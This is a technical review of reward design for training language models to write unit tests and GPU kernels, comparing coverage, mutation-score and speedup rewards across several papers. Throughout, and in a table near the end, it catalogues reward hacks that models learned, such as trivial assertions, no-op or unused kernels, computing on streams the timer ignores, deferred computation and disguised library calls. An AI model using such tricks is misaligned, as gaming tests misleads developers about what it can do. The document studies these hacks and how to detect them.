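*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of the problem with rewarding line coverage. The assertion "f(x) is not None" can execute every line of the function f, but it checks only that f returned something, so it can pass even when nearly every answer is wrong.

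Suppose a developer makes ten copies of the median function, called mutants, and plants one bug in each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test catches. Three tests might each call the function with a different kind of list and check only that it returns something for the non-empty lists. These tests might catch two mutants, one that crashes and one that returns nothing. If they made the same calls but checked for the correct medians, they might catch nine.

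A coverage reward can give a score of 1 both to tests that check for a specific answer and to tests that accept any answer. If the reward also requires the tests to pass on a correct program, it favours the weaker tests, which accept any answer and so have almost no risk of failing. To write a test that checks for a specific answer, the model has to work out that answer, and it will sometimes get it wrong.

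### Rewarding the bugs a test catches

Huang and colleagues therefore gave coverage no weight. Their basic reward for a set of tests is

0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference program) + 0.8 × (mutation score)

and tests that do not run earn nothing. In the median example, the weak tests earn 0.36 and the strong ones 0.92. If the model got one of the strong tests wrong and the other two caught only six bugs, it would still earn about 0.61. The mutation score is a ratio between 0 and 1, just like line coverage, but a test has to notice wrong behaviour to raise it.

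They trained Qwen3.5 4B with GRPO on about 10,500 Python functions and added two refinements. One credits each test for the bugs it is the first to catch. If three tests are first to catch 40, 2 and 0 bugs out of 100, their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0. Subtracting the average and halving the result gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07, which are added to the advantages for each test's text. The other refinement is a bonus for short test suites. A suite gets it only if no other suite in the group is better without using more tests, or equally good with fewer tests.

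| Training | Mutation score (%) | Statement coverage (%) | Tests that pass on the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| Basic reward | 18.9 | 31.0 | 42.0 |
| Basic reward and credit per test | 40.0 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| Basic reward and bonus for short suites | 41.2 | 57.8 | 77.1 |
| Basic reward and both refinements | 49.9 | 63.1 | 68.8 |

These results come from a benchmark of 2,126 functions and include at most the first five tests in each suite. Statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, tripled even though the reward didn't include it. This is expected because a test can't catch a bug in code it never runs.

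The basic reward did little by itself, so most of the improvement came from the refinements. Huang and colleagues give a sensible argument for leaving out a coverage reward, but they report no run that tests it.

On the other benchmarks, coverage and bug detection did move in opposite directions. On tasks from large open-source projects, the basic reward raised statement coverage from 18.6% to 22.9%, while the mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. On competitive-programming problems, which used wrong programs that people had submitted instead of planted bugs, coverage rose from 24.5% to 25.7%, and the share of wrong programs caught fell from 11.6% to 10.0%. These changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

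Mutation score has weaknesses too. Some planted changes do not alter what the program does, so no test can catch them. Others crash the program as soon as a test reaches them, so even an assertion as weak as `f(x) is not None` catches them. Giving credit to the first test that catches a bug also favours tests that come early in the file. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a reward that avoids this bias by dividing the credit for each bug among all the assertions that detect it.

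### Changing the curve

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a coverage reward to train a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, whose tests help choose the best of many candidate programs. Each set of tests gained or lost a point for format. It also scored −2 if it crashed, −1.5 if it expected a wrong answer from a correct program, and its branch coverage, between 0 and 1, if it passed.

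This reward gives the model no reason to check answers carefully. Tests that reach every branch and check for specific answers score 1 − 2.5e on average, where e is the probability that a specific answer is wrong. Tests that accept any answer can reach the same branches and always score 1.

The problem Shi and colleagues noticed was a different one. Their model favoured ordinary inputs and neglected boundary conditions. They attribute this to a diminishing reward at high coverage. Strictly speaking, a linear reward pays the same for every extra branch, but the last branches are usually the hardest to reach, so the reward for a given effort falls. They replaced the linear reward with a convex one, which rises slowly at first and steeply at the end:

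r = (exp(α × coverage) − 1) / (exp(α) − 1)

Here α sets how sharply the curve bends. With α at 3, 50% coverage earns 0.18, 90% earns 0.73, and full coverage still earns 1, so the last ten points of coverage are worth 0.27 instead of 0.10. Fu and colleagues recommended the opposite shape for chat models, a reward that rises quickly and then levels off.

Shi and colleagues also adjusted the reward based on the difficulty of the program under test, which they estimated from its code. For harder programs, they gave passing tests a larger reward and wrong expected answers a smaller penalty.

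| Reward | MBPP+, tests that pass (%) | MBPP+, branch coverage (%) | HumanEval+, tests that pass (%) | HumanEval+, branch coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without either change | 69.5 | 89.8 | 68.1 | 94.8 |
| With the difficulty adjustment | 80.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.6 |
| With the convex curve | 71.4 | 96.8 | 79.2 | 97.4 |
| With both | 83.7 | 97.4 | 85.9 | 97.5 |

The runs with the convex curve had branch coverage about 5 to 7 points higher on MBPP+ and about 3 points higher on HumanEval+, but the training settings make it hard to credit the curve for this. Shi and colleagues list two rollouts per task, and their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If two rollouts earn rewards a and b, with a the larger, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is (a − b)/2. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1 whatever the values of a and b, so any curve that rises with coverage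 produces the same updates. (Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently and gets ±0.71, which is also the same for every such curve.)

The difficulty adjustment has the same problem. Both rollouts test the same program, so the adjustment changes the size of their rewards but almost never their order. If training used the listed settings, the improvements must have another cause. They could be due to chance variation between runs, or the runs without the convex curve may have left coverage out of the reward altogether. In that case, the table compares training with and without a coverage reward and does not isolate the curve's effect.

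Better evidence that the tests were useful comes from using them to select programs. Llama 3 8B wrote 100 programs for each HumanEval+ problem, and Shi and colleagues picked the one that passed the most tests. With tests from the untrained model, the chosen program was correct 55.8% of the time, barely better than the 53.4% they report without selection. With tests from the trained model, it was correct 72.1% of the time. Tests that accepted any answer could not have improved the selection, so the model evidently did not reach full coverage by writing such tests. After training, it did write fewer assertions per HumanEval+ problem, 2.4 compared with 4.4 before, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra assertion risks a failure.

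Their theoretical case for rewarding coverage overlooks weak assertions. A test passes a correct program with probability p, and they take the probability that it passes a wrong one to be 1 − pc, where c is the branch coverage. Passing the test is then evidence of correctness whenever

p > 1/(1 + c)

With 97% coverage, p only needs to exceed 0.51. The formula assumes that a test with a valid assertion exposes any fault it reaches. The assertion "f(x) is not None" is valid for almost every correct program, so p is close to 1. If a test with this assertion also reaches every branch, the formula predicts that wrong programs have almost no chance of passing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't reliably establish whether a program is correct, and they propose planting bugs as a remedy.

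### When coverage is the goal

Rewarding coverage makes more sense when something other than the test checks the results. Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026), in *CovR*, trained models to write testbenches, programs that feed input signals to a simulated circuit. A separate reference model predicts the correct outputs, so the testbench only has to exercise the circuit thoroughly. The reward is

F × (0.02 + P × (0.13 + 0.85 × coverage))

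where F is 1 if the answer has the right format, P is 1 if the testbench compiles and runs, and both are otherwise 0. Coverage is an average over measures such as lines, branches and signals that change value. A testbench that runs but exercises nothing earns only 0.15 out of 1.

Reinforcement learning raised the average coverage of a 4-billion-parameter model from 71.3% to 86.5% on one group of tasks. The average counts a testbench that fails to run as zero, and most of the improvement came from writing more testbenches that ran. The share that ran rose from 77.9% to 90.8%, while coverage among testbenches that ran rose only from about 92% to 95%.

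Abdelatty and colleagues then added a trained model to two existing systems for checking circuits, CorrectBench and PRO-V-R1. They planted ten bugs in each circuit and counted how often each complete system caught all ten.

| System and tasks | Coverage before (%) | Coverage after (%) | Caught all ten bugs before (%) | Caught all ten bugs after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench, VerilogEval and RTLLM | 20.8 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
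| CorrectBench, CVDP | 1.4 | 25.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| PRO-V-R1, VerilogEval and RTLLM | 67.2 | 79.3 | 28.6 | 32.0 |
| PRO-V-R1, CVDP | 38.2 | 55.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Coverage rose by an average of 19 points and the bug measure by 1.2. The bug measure counts a system that catches nine bugs out of ten as a failure, so detection may have improved more than these figures suggest. The extra inputs also exposed mistakes in the reference models, and in three of the four comparisons fewer systems accepted a bug-free circuit. Abdelatty and colleagues reasonably count exposing these mistakes as a benefit, because they were already there. The mistakes also suggest that the checker was limiting how much the better inputs could achieve.

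In their survey, Masud and colleagues similarly recommend basing the main reward for test generation on the results of running the tests, and using coverage as the reward for fuzzing. Fuzzing tries large numbers of unusual inputs to make a program fail. Crashes are easy to detect, so these inputs don't need expected answers. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes the general point that rewarding one property of a test, such as coverage, does not show that another has improved.

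### Why models write trivial kernels

Runtime coverage is meant to prevent lazy optimisation. In the *Dr. Kernel* case with coverage of 0.014%, the model wrote a kernel only for a simple summation. In the case with 86.15%, it combined most of the operations into its own kernels. Combining operations, known as fusion, can save time because the GPU doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

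Liu and colleagues originally rewarded each correct program with 1 plus its speedup, capped at 3. A lazy kernel that runs at the reference speed earns 2 under this reward, and a more difficult kernel that runs 1.2 times as fast earns 2.2. A wrong program earns nothing, so the difficult kernel has the higher average reward only if it is correct at least 91% as often as the lazy one. A model that often makes mistakes in difficult kernels therefore earns more on average by writing lazy ones.

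Liu and colleagues first considered whether unstable training, rather than the reward, was the problem. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that updates its weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The researchers discarded answers for which the two disagreed by more than 0.1% on average per token, or very strongly on any single token. Training became more stable, but the share of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference still levelled off. They concluded that the reward itself caused the plateau.

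### Adding runtime coverage

The revised reward for each attempt is

R = C + C × min(speedup, 3) + C × PR

where C is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. PR, which stands for profiling ratio, is the runtime coverage. A lazy kernel still earns about 2. Suppose the ambitious kernel replaces operations that took 90% of the reference program's time, and the whole program runs 1.2 times as fast. Its runtime coverage is 0.88, so it earns 3.08, and it now has to be correct only 65% as often as the lazy kernel to earn more on average.

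Liu and colleagues also filtered the training data by runtime coverage. They kept each answer with probability

min(1, max(0, (PR − 0.3)/0.1))

so training never used an answer with coverage of 0.3 or less, used half of those at 0.35, and used all of those at 0.4 or more.

Liu and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on 8,000 examples from GPT-5. The models had three attempts at each task and saw test results and timings after each one. Each attempt received credit for its own reward and for the rewards of later attempts. The training compared each rollout with the average of the others but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a reward term still mattered.

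### What the ablations show

The check for kernels that never execute had the clearest effect. Without it, training stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, the share of the larger model's answers that failed the check fell from about 20% to 3% on KernelBench's second level, whose tasks combine several operations. On the first level, whose tasks are single operations, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. These rates exclude cheats that the check can't detect, such as kernels that run but contribute nothing to the answer.

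Adding the coverage reward and the filter substantially raised the share of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, and made training more stable. Liu and colleagues also tried a filter that kept every answer with coverage of at least 0.3 and discarded the rest. It did worse than the gradual version but was still more stable than training without the coverage reward or the filter. They suggest that keeping some middling answers helps the model explore. They show these comparisons as training curves and report no repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

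| Model, second level of KernelBench | At least as fast as the reference (%) | At least 1.2 times as fast (%) | At least 1.5 times as fast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 46.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 14 billion parameters, after | 49.2 | 25.6 | 7.4 |

The smaller model became much better at writing fast kernels. But among its programs that at least matched the reference's speed, the share that were 1.2 times as fast fell from 64% to 43%. Some laziness may have remained, or the model may have begun to succeed on tasks where a large speedup is harder to achieve.

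PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically, can also deliver many of the gains. When Liu and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter model's answers with compiled reference programs, 23.5% were at least as fast and only 1.9% were at least 1.2 times as fast. GPT-5's figures were similar, at 22.1% and 3.6%. High runtime coverage shows that the model's kernels account for much of the runtime, but it doesn't show that they are faster than what existing tools produce.

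### Does the speed term dominate?

A model could also raise its runtime coverage by writing slow kernels, which take up more of the running time. Liu and colleagues argue that this is not a danger, because coverage cannot exceed 1, so "the speedup term naturally dominates".

A short calculation, which is not in *Dr. Kernel*, tests this. Let the reference program take 1 unit of time. The model's kernels replace operations that took a share f of that time, and take time k themselves. The other operations take as long as before, so the new program takes 1 − f + k. Its speedup is 1/(1 − f + k) and its runtime coverage is k/(1 − f + k). As long as the speedup is below the cap of 3, the two add up to

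(1 + k)/(1 − f + k) = 1 + f × speedup

Liu and colleagues are right for a fixed set of replaced operations, because slowing a kernel lowers the speedup by more than it raises coverage, so their sum falls. The exception is when the speedup exceeds 3, where the reward caps it. With f at 0.9 and k at 0.1, the speedup is 5 and coverage is 0.5. Slowing the kernel until the speedup is exactly 3 raises coverage to 0.7 without lowering the capped speedup. Speedups this large are rare, so the exception probably matters little.

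The argument fails when the model can choose how much to replace. If it replaces everything, f is 1 and the sum is 1 + 1/k, which is more than the untouched reference program's 1 however slow the replacement is. The check for unexecuted kernels would reject the untouched reference, but a lazy kernel passes the check and has a sum of about 1, so the slow replacement's sum is still higher.

| Program | f | k | Speedup | Runtime coverage | Sum | Filter |
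|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy kernel | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Discards |
| Replaces everything, at half speed | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Keeps |
| Replaces 40%, in half the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | Discards |
| Replaces everything, at the same speed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Keeps |
| Replaces 90%, with good fusion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.50 | Keeps |

A program that takes twice as long as the reference gets the same reward as one that is 1.25 times as fast. Even infinitely fast kernels for the same 40% of the work would raise the reward only to 1.67, the sum of a 1.67 speedup and zero coverage. That is less than the 1.70 given to a complete replacement that runs at 70% of the reference speed.

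The maximum values of the two terms, 3 for speedup and 1 for coverage, are a poor guide to their relative influence on the reward because most speedups are far below 3. Only 7.4% of the larger model's answers on the second level reached 1.5. Speedup often differs by a few tenths of a point between a good kernel and a mediocre one, while coverage can differ by almost a full point.

The reward can also rise when a model replaces one more PyTorch operation with a slower kernel. If the sum of the two terms is V, the replacement raises it whenever the new kernel takes less than V/(V − 1) times as long as the operation it replaces. This limit falls from 3 times at V = 1.5 to 1.67 times at V = 2.5, so the incentive to write slow kernels is strongest for models that have not yet learned to write fast ones.

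### Fast kernels that the filter discards

The table shows that the filter removes the genuine 1.25× speedup and keeps the half-speed replacement. This happens because a faster kernel takes up less of the running time, which lowers its coverage. If the model replaces a share f of the work, the highest possible speedup is 1/(1 − f), and

runtime coverage = 1 − (speedup / highest possible speedup)

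Coverage is therefore 0.3 or less whenever a program reaches at least 70% of the highest possible speedup. Training never sees such a program.

When a model replaces 40% of the work, the filter favors slower kernels. A kernel that takes as long as the operations it replaces always passes. If it takes three quarters as long, the program is 1.11 times as fast as the reference, and the filter keeps it a third of the time. If it takes half as long, the program is 1.25 times as fast, and the filter always discards it. The problem disappears when the model replaces most of the work, because the highest possible speedup is then far beyond what models usually achieve. If the model replaces 90% of the work, the filter would only discard programs at least 7 times as fast as the reference.

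A useless kernel could also get past the filter. Suppose a program runs all the original operations and adds a kernel that takes as long as they do and contributes nothing. Its speedup is 0.5 and its coverage is 0.5, so it gets the same reward as a lazy kernel, but the filter keeps it. If most of the other rollouts fail, training would reinforce the program.

Measuring f directly would avoid these errors. The developer would time each operation in the reference program and add up the times of those the model replaced, so a kernel's own speed would not affect its coverage. This is harder to automate when a model fuses or reorders operations, because the profiler may not show which parts of the reference program each kernel replaces.

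### Evidence on whether models exploit it

These calculations show only an incentive to exploit the reward. Liu and colleagues report no increase in slow, complete replacements. The rise in programs at least 1.2 times as fast shows that the model also learned to write useful kernels. A complete replacement can be hard to get right, and it earns nothing if it gives a wrong answer.

One of their examples is weak evidence that the model was not exploiting the coverage reward. In the program with 86.15% coverage, the model used cuDNN, NVIDIA's highly optimised library, for a convolution. During training it had tried to write convolutions in Triton but could not match the library, and it concentrated on fusing other operations. A model maximising coverage would have had some reason to keep its own slower version. The evidence is weak because a slower kernel raises the reward only up to a point.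 If the program was 1.5 times as fast as the reference, for instance, a Triton convolution would have raised the reward only if it took less than 1.73 times as long as the library's.

The most direct test would count correct programs that are slower than the reference, with and without the coverage reward. The published scores don't provide this count, because a slow correct program scores the same as a wrong one. No later work appears to have tested the claim that speed dominates. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) reuses the coverage reward and the filter in a system for optimising CUDA kernels.

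*iCoder-27B* (2026) reports a related problem with a rule that was too broad. In an early version, the model earned rewards by handing the computation to PyTorch behind a nominal Triton wrapper, or by adding a kernel that only copied its input. The developers gave such programs zero reward. When they applied the rule against using PyTorch to every task, it also rejected valid KernelBench solutions that ran faster, because KernelBench allows a program to replace some operations and leave the rest to PyTorch. They then limited the rule to tasks that forbid handing work to PyTorch. The *Dr. Kernel* filter could discard useful partial replacements for a similar reason.

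Slow kernels may also be worth tolerating during training, because a slow complete replacement might be a first step towards a fast one. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that improves kernels over many rounds and can return to any earlier correct version, including slow ones. On one problem, the best sequence of revisions raised the speedup from 6.25 to 27.36, although 76 of its 270 steps brought no improvement or made the kernel slower. But this system keeps slow versions available while rewarding only speed. *Dr. Kernel* already gives an early attempt credit for the rewards of later ones, so a useful first step can earn a reward without a bonus for coverage.

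A developer could remove the incentive by rewarding coverage only when the program is faster than the reference. The half-speed replacement in the table would then earn 0.5 for speed and coverage together, while the genuine 1.25× speedup would still earn 1.5. The filter would need the same condition, or an exception for programs with a clear speedup. Timing noise would matter more, because a tiny measurement error could add or remove up to a full point for a program close to the reference speed. Phasing in the coverage reward, say between speedups of 1.0 and 1.2, would reduce this effect.

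## Reports from developers training models to write GPU kernels

Developers who reward kernels for speed have also seen programs that skip the computation or do it after the timer has stopped. A cap on the speed reward reduces the reward for exploits that make a program look much faster than it is. Other programs call an existing library to do the computation and add a kernel that does no useful work. These run at about the speed of the reference, well below any cap, so lowering the cap doesn't affect their reward.

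### Work done outside the timed period

The largest reported count of false speedups comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a model to speed up the 250 tasks in KernelBench using CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench's timer followed only the main one. The model learned to create extra streams and run the computation there, so the timer stopped almost at once while the computation continued. The right answer was ready by the time the checker compared the outputs.

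Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) exploited a timer that did not wait for every stream to finish. This produced what appeared to be an overall 18-fold speedup, with no real gain. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to wait for all streams.

They saw three other ways to get a false speedup:

- Some programs reduced the size of the task, for example by processing a smaller batch of data than the reference did.
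- Some stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned the stored result when a new input arrived at the same address. The stored answer belongs to different data, so it should fail the correctness test, but the test allows small differences and a few such programs passed.
- Some returned an object that looked like a finished result but held only the inputs. The computation ran when the checker read the object, after the timer had stopped.

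Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with finding the last of these exploits. An earlier post about the project, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), lists only the other three. Counts of hacking in developers' reports are therefore best read as minimums.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found a related gap in KernelBench. The test ran the reference program first, and the model's program could then receive the same memory for its output, with the reference's answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass because the rest was already there. They fixed this by running the model's program first.

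Careful timing does not prevent these exploits. Li and colleagues ran each program on its own GPU, alternating it with the reference in random order for 30 minutes, and took the median of seven averages. If the speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the test on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two agreed within 10%. A random timing error is unlikely to pass these checks, but a program that hides its work on another stream passes because it gets the same false time on every GPU.

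### What the 1.5 in CUDA-L1's formula means

Li and colleagues also bounded the reward. If r is a program's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, the smoothed reward is

clip((r − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5)

where clip cuts off anything outside the two limits. They explain the choice of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch is already significant, and DeepReinforce calls it the "maximum reasonable speedup". However, the formula divides by σ before it clips, so the limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean speedup is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the limit is a speedup of 2. If a few enormous values raise the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 10, the limit is 18.

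The limit therefore weakens as an exploit spreads. Suppose a share q of programs all have the same false speedup and the rest all have the same smaller, real speedup. By the algebra used earlier for a small reward, the false speedups are √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the mean. This is more than 1.5 only while q is below about 31%. At the 32.8% that Li and colleagues found, it is 1.43, so the formula would not clip the false speedups. DeepReinforce's version updates the mean and standard deviation every 100 iterations, so it would clip a new exploit's speedups at first but not once the exploit was common.

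After smoothing, Li and colleagues apply standard GRPO, which weakens the bound further. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the smoothing when there is only one false speedup in the group, as it does for other bounds.

False speedups can also reach the model through its prompts. Each prompt contains two earlier programs, their speedups and an instruction to write a better one. The software groups past programs by score and picks groups at random, with the odds of picking a group rising exponentially with its score. At a temperature of 1, for instance, it would be about nine million times as likely to pick a group with a speedup of 18 first as one with a speedup of 2. The smoothing appears to apply only to the training reward, so it would not keep a successful hack out of the prompts.

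This makes the project's other defences more important. When a reward rises sharply, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, examines the program, with the three most similar known hacks in its prompt. DeepReinforce reports that this model has a detection accuracy of over 60%, and that a database of more than 500 hacks improves it by 25%. Because only a sharp rise triggers the check, a hack with a modest false speedup could escape it.

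### Kernels added for show

*AutoTriton* used a pass-or-fail reward with no speed term, and its model still learned to avoid writing kernels. Before reinforcement learning, only 4 answers on each benchmark lacked the Triton marker. As noted earlier, 18 and 25 answers lacked it after training on test results alone, compared with 5 and 6 when a rule also required the marker. Training on test results alone therefore caused most of the problem, and adding the rule prevented nearly all of the increase.

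The rule did not ensure that the kernels did anything. Some answers included a kernel with the right marker but never called it. Others used a kernel only for a simple final step and left the convolution, the computationally intensive part, to PyTorch. When the developers skipped the initial training on example kernels, reward still rose, but most answers contained a kernel that never ran. These shortcuts probably help explain why AutoTriton scored so much worse under TritonRL's full checks than on output tests alone.

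Baronio and colleagues did reward speed. A correct program earned 0.3 plus its speedup, with no cap, and a wrong one earned nothing. A smaller model that they tried first, with 7 billion parameters, earned this reward in three ways:

- It copied the PyTorch reference.
- It wrote a faulty kernel inside an error handler that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed.
- It declared its program to be an extension of the reference program, which supplied the working code.

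A copy of the reference has a speedup of 1 and earns a reward of 1.3, more than the 0.8 for a genuine kernel that runs at half the reference speed. Baronio and colleagues suggest that hacking appears when the task is too hard for the model, because only the hacked programs then earn a reward. They sampled 16 programs per task, so a single copy among 15 failures would get an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size.

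The developers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it still left convolutions to PyTorch and wrote kernels only for simple operations. They then gave zero to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or contained the words "try", "except" or "pass", which the error-handler and extension tricks used. Word searches like this are easy to run, but they can also penalize legitimate code that contains the same words.

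*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) found that a much more capable model can cheat in similar ways. It describes six hacks, all of which either leave the required computation to the standard library or skip it. The table combines them with the exploits from the other reports.

| Exploit | What the program does | Described by | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
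| Hidden work | Computes on a stream the timer ignores | Li and colleagues | Waiting for every stream |
| Late computation | Computes only when the checker reads the output | Li and colleagues | Requiring an ordinary result held in memory |
| Stored result | Returns an old answer for a reused address | Li and colleagues | Inputs with clearly different answers |
| Smaller task | Reduces the batch size or other dimensions | Li and colleagues | Fixing the sizes outside the program |
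| Leftover output | Computes part of the result and keeps the reference's answer for the rest | Baronio and colleagues | Running the model's program first |
| Library call | Calls the standard operation instead of a kernel | Baronio and colleagues, Tehrani and colleagues | Banning the operation |
| Identity kernel | Copies a finished result without changing it | Tehrani and colleagues | Examining what the kernel computes |
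| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one | Tehrani and colleagues | Examining what the kernel computes |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards its result | Tehrani and colleagues | Tracing which results reach the output |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Tehrani and colleagues | Recording which kernels run |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | *AutoTriton*, Tehrani and colleagues | Recording which kernels run |

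Tehrani and colleagues use two checks. The first starts at the program's entry point and follows every name it mentions to see whether any leads to a kernel. It catches forgotten kernels, and library calls in programs that have no kernel. It will probably miss ghost optimisations, because the code mentions the kernel even though the branch never runs. It will probably also miss identity kernels, no-op kernels and kernels with unused output, because the program does call them. The second check, in which GPT-5 reads the program and looks for known or new kinds of hack, therefore has to catch most of the listed hacks. A record of which kernels ran would catch ghost optimisations without relying on GPT-5.

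After training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of 264 test problems on the first attempt, up from 43.7%. The share that ran faster than programs from TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in speed partly to their reward, which they had not tuned strongly for speed.

### Why a detected exploit should rank last

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, describe the training of iCoder-27B, in which an AI agent designed and ran most of the experiments. To deter the nominal Triton wrappers and copying kernels mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues settled on this reward for kernels:

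- 1.0 for a correct program with a speedup above 1.05
- 0.5 for any other correct program
- 0.2 for a program that compiles but is wrong
- 0.05 for a program that does not compile
- 0 for a program in which a check detects an exploit

Yang and colleagues set the reward for a detected exploit to zero because a graded penalty could still encourage the exploit. If they had instead subtracted 0.3 from the 0.5 for correct output, a detected exploit would have earned 0.2. In a group where the other seven programs do not compile, that would be the highest reward, and their version of GRPO would give the exploit an advantage of +2.47, the same as a genuine solution would get in its place. With a reward of zero, the exploit ranks below the seven failures and gets an advantage of −2.47.

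iCoder-27B's reward gives 0.05 to a program that fails to compile and zero to a detected exploit, so the exploit ranks last and training can discourage it. With Baronio and colleagues' reward, a detected exploit and an honest failure both earn zero. If a group contains one exploit and 15 failures, every advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit. iCoder-27B's reward also has no effect if all eight programs use the exploit, because they all earn zero. A check therefore works best if developers add it while honest attempts are still common.

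When detected exploits receive the lowest reward, false alarms do more harm. The first rule against PyTorch calls also applied to KernelBench tasks, where such calls are allowed. Valid solutions that used them therefore earned less than programs that did not compile, and training pushed the model away from genuine improvements.

What counts as an exploit can depend on the task. In one of DeepReinforce's showcase results, the task is to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, and does an ordinary matrix multiplication. The model's program instead scales each row of the other matrix and runs 64 times as fast. The improvement is real, but the program is a single line of PyTorch with no custom kernel, so it would score zero under Tehrani and colleagues' rules.

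DeepReinforce's fastest result, a 120-fold speedup, is a harder case. The program checks whether a certain setting is zero and, if so, skips the whole computation. This is legitimate if that setting always gives the same answer, but such a task is a poor test of whether a model can write kernels. Tehrani and colleagues removed KernelBench problems that a program could solve by filling the output with a constant. Caps and exploit checks would not have made those problems useful.

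The reward of 0.2 for compiling is a separate risk. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded programs that compiled or ran, their model began to write kernels that compiled but were incorrect. By the reasoning used earlier for stubs, the model must write more than one correct but slow kernel for every two that fail to compile if honest attempts are to earn more than a wrong program that always compiles. iCoder-27B could probably meet this condition on many tasks, because it solved 40% of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and 60% of its combined ones before reinforcement learning.

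### How much a false speedup can earn

Developers have chosen very different bounds. In AMDKernelVault, the speed reward for a speedup of s is

min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5)

which reaches its maximum at a speedup of 4. It has to apply only to kernels faster than the reference, since squaring would otherwise reward a fourfold slowdown as much as a fourfold speedup. A July 2026 paper on multi-turn training for CUDA uses log₂ s, clipped to between −0.5 and 4, so its upper limit is a speedup of 16. Stanford researchers training models to write kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, cap the speedup at 3 and also clip outliers. Dr. Kernel uses the same cap.

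Tehrani and colleagues use an S-shaped curve. A correct kernel earns

1/(1 + exp(−(1 + s − 1.8)))

which approaches 1 as the speedup grows. Their speedups are relative to compiled PyTorch code, a harder standard than the ordinary PyTorch used by Baronio and colleagues.

The table shows what four kernels would earn under each rule, assuming all of them pass the checks. The first three rows give only the speed term, and the others give the whole reward. The last column divides the extra reward for the false speedup by the extra reward for a real speedup of 1.2, both measured relative to a kernel that matches the reference.

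| Reward | Half the reference speed | Same speed | Real 1.2× | False speedup at the limit | Ratio of extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDKernelVault | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 1.5 | 58 |
| Clipped logarithm (multi-turn CUDA) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.263 | 4 | 15 |
| Cap of 3 (Stanford) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 10 |
| S-shaped curve (Tehrani and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1 | 9 |
| Steps (Yang and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
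| No cap (Baronio and colleagues), false 18× | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 18.3 | 85 |

AMDKernelVault's maximum of 1.5 is half the Stanford cap, but it makes a false speedup far more attractive relative to a modest real one because it squares the logarithm. Squaring makes small timing errors almost worthless, since a measured speedup of 1.05 earns only 0.002. But a real speedup of 1.2 also earns almost nothing, and a real doubling of speed earns only 0.375. The maximum of a bounded term is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless one also knows what ordinary honest work earns.

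At the other extreme, Yang and colleagues' stepped reward stops rising once a program is 5% faster than the reference, so larger speedups earn nothing more, whether they are false or real. The threshold is also so low that a small timing error could double a correct program's reward.

The table also shows why a cap cannot deal with disguised library calls, which run at about the reference speed. Under the logarithm, the Stanford cap, the S-shaped curve and the uncapped reward, such a program earns more than a genuine kernel at half that speed. A weak model's first working kernels are often slow, so these rewards favour the library call while the model is learning to write its own kernels. AMDKernelVault's formula and Yang and colleagues' steps give both programs the same reward, which removes the extra incentive to call the library but does not favour the genuine kernel.

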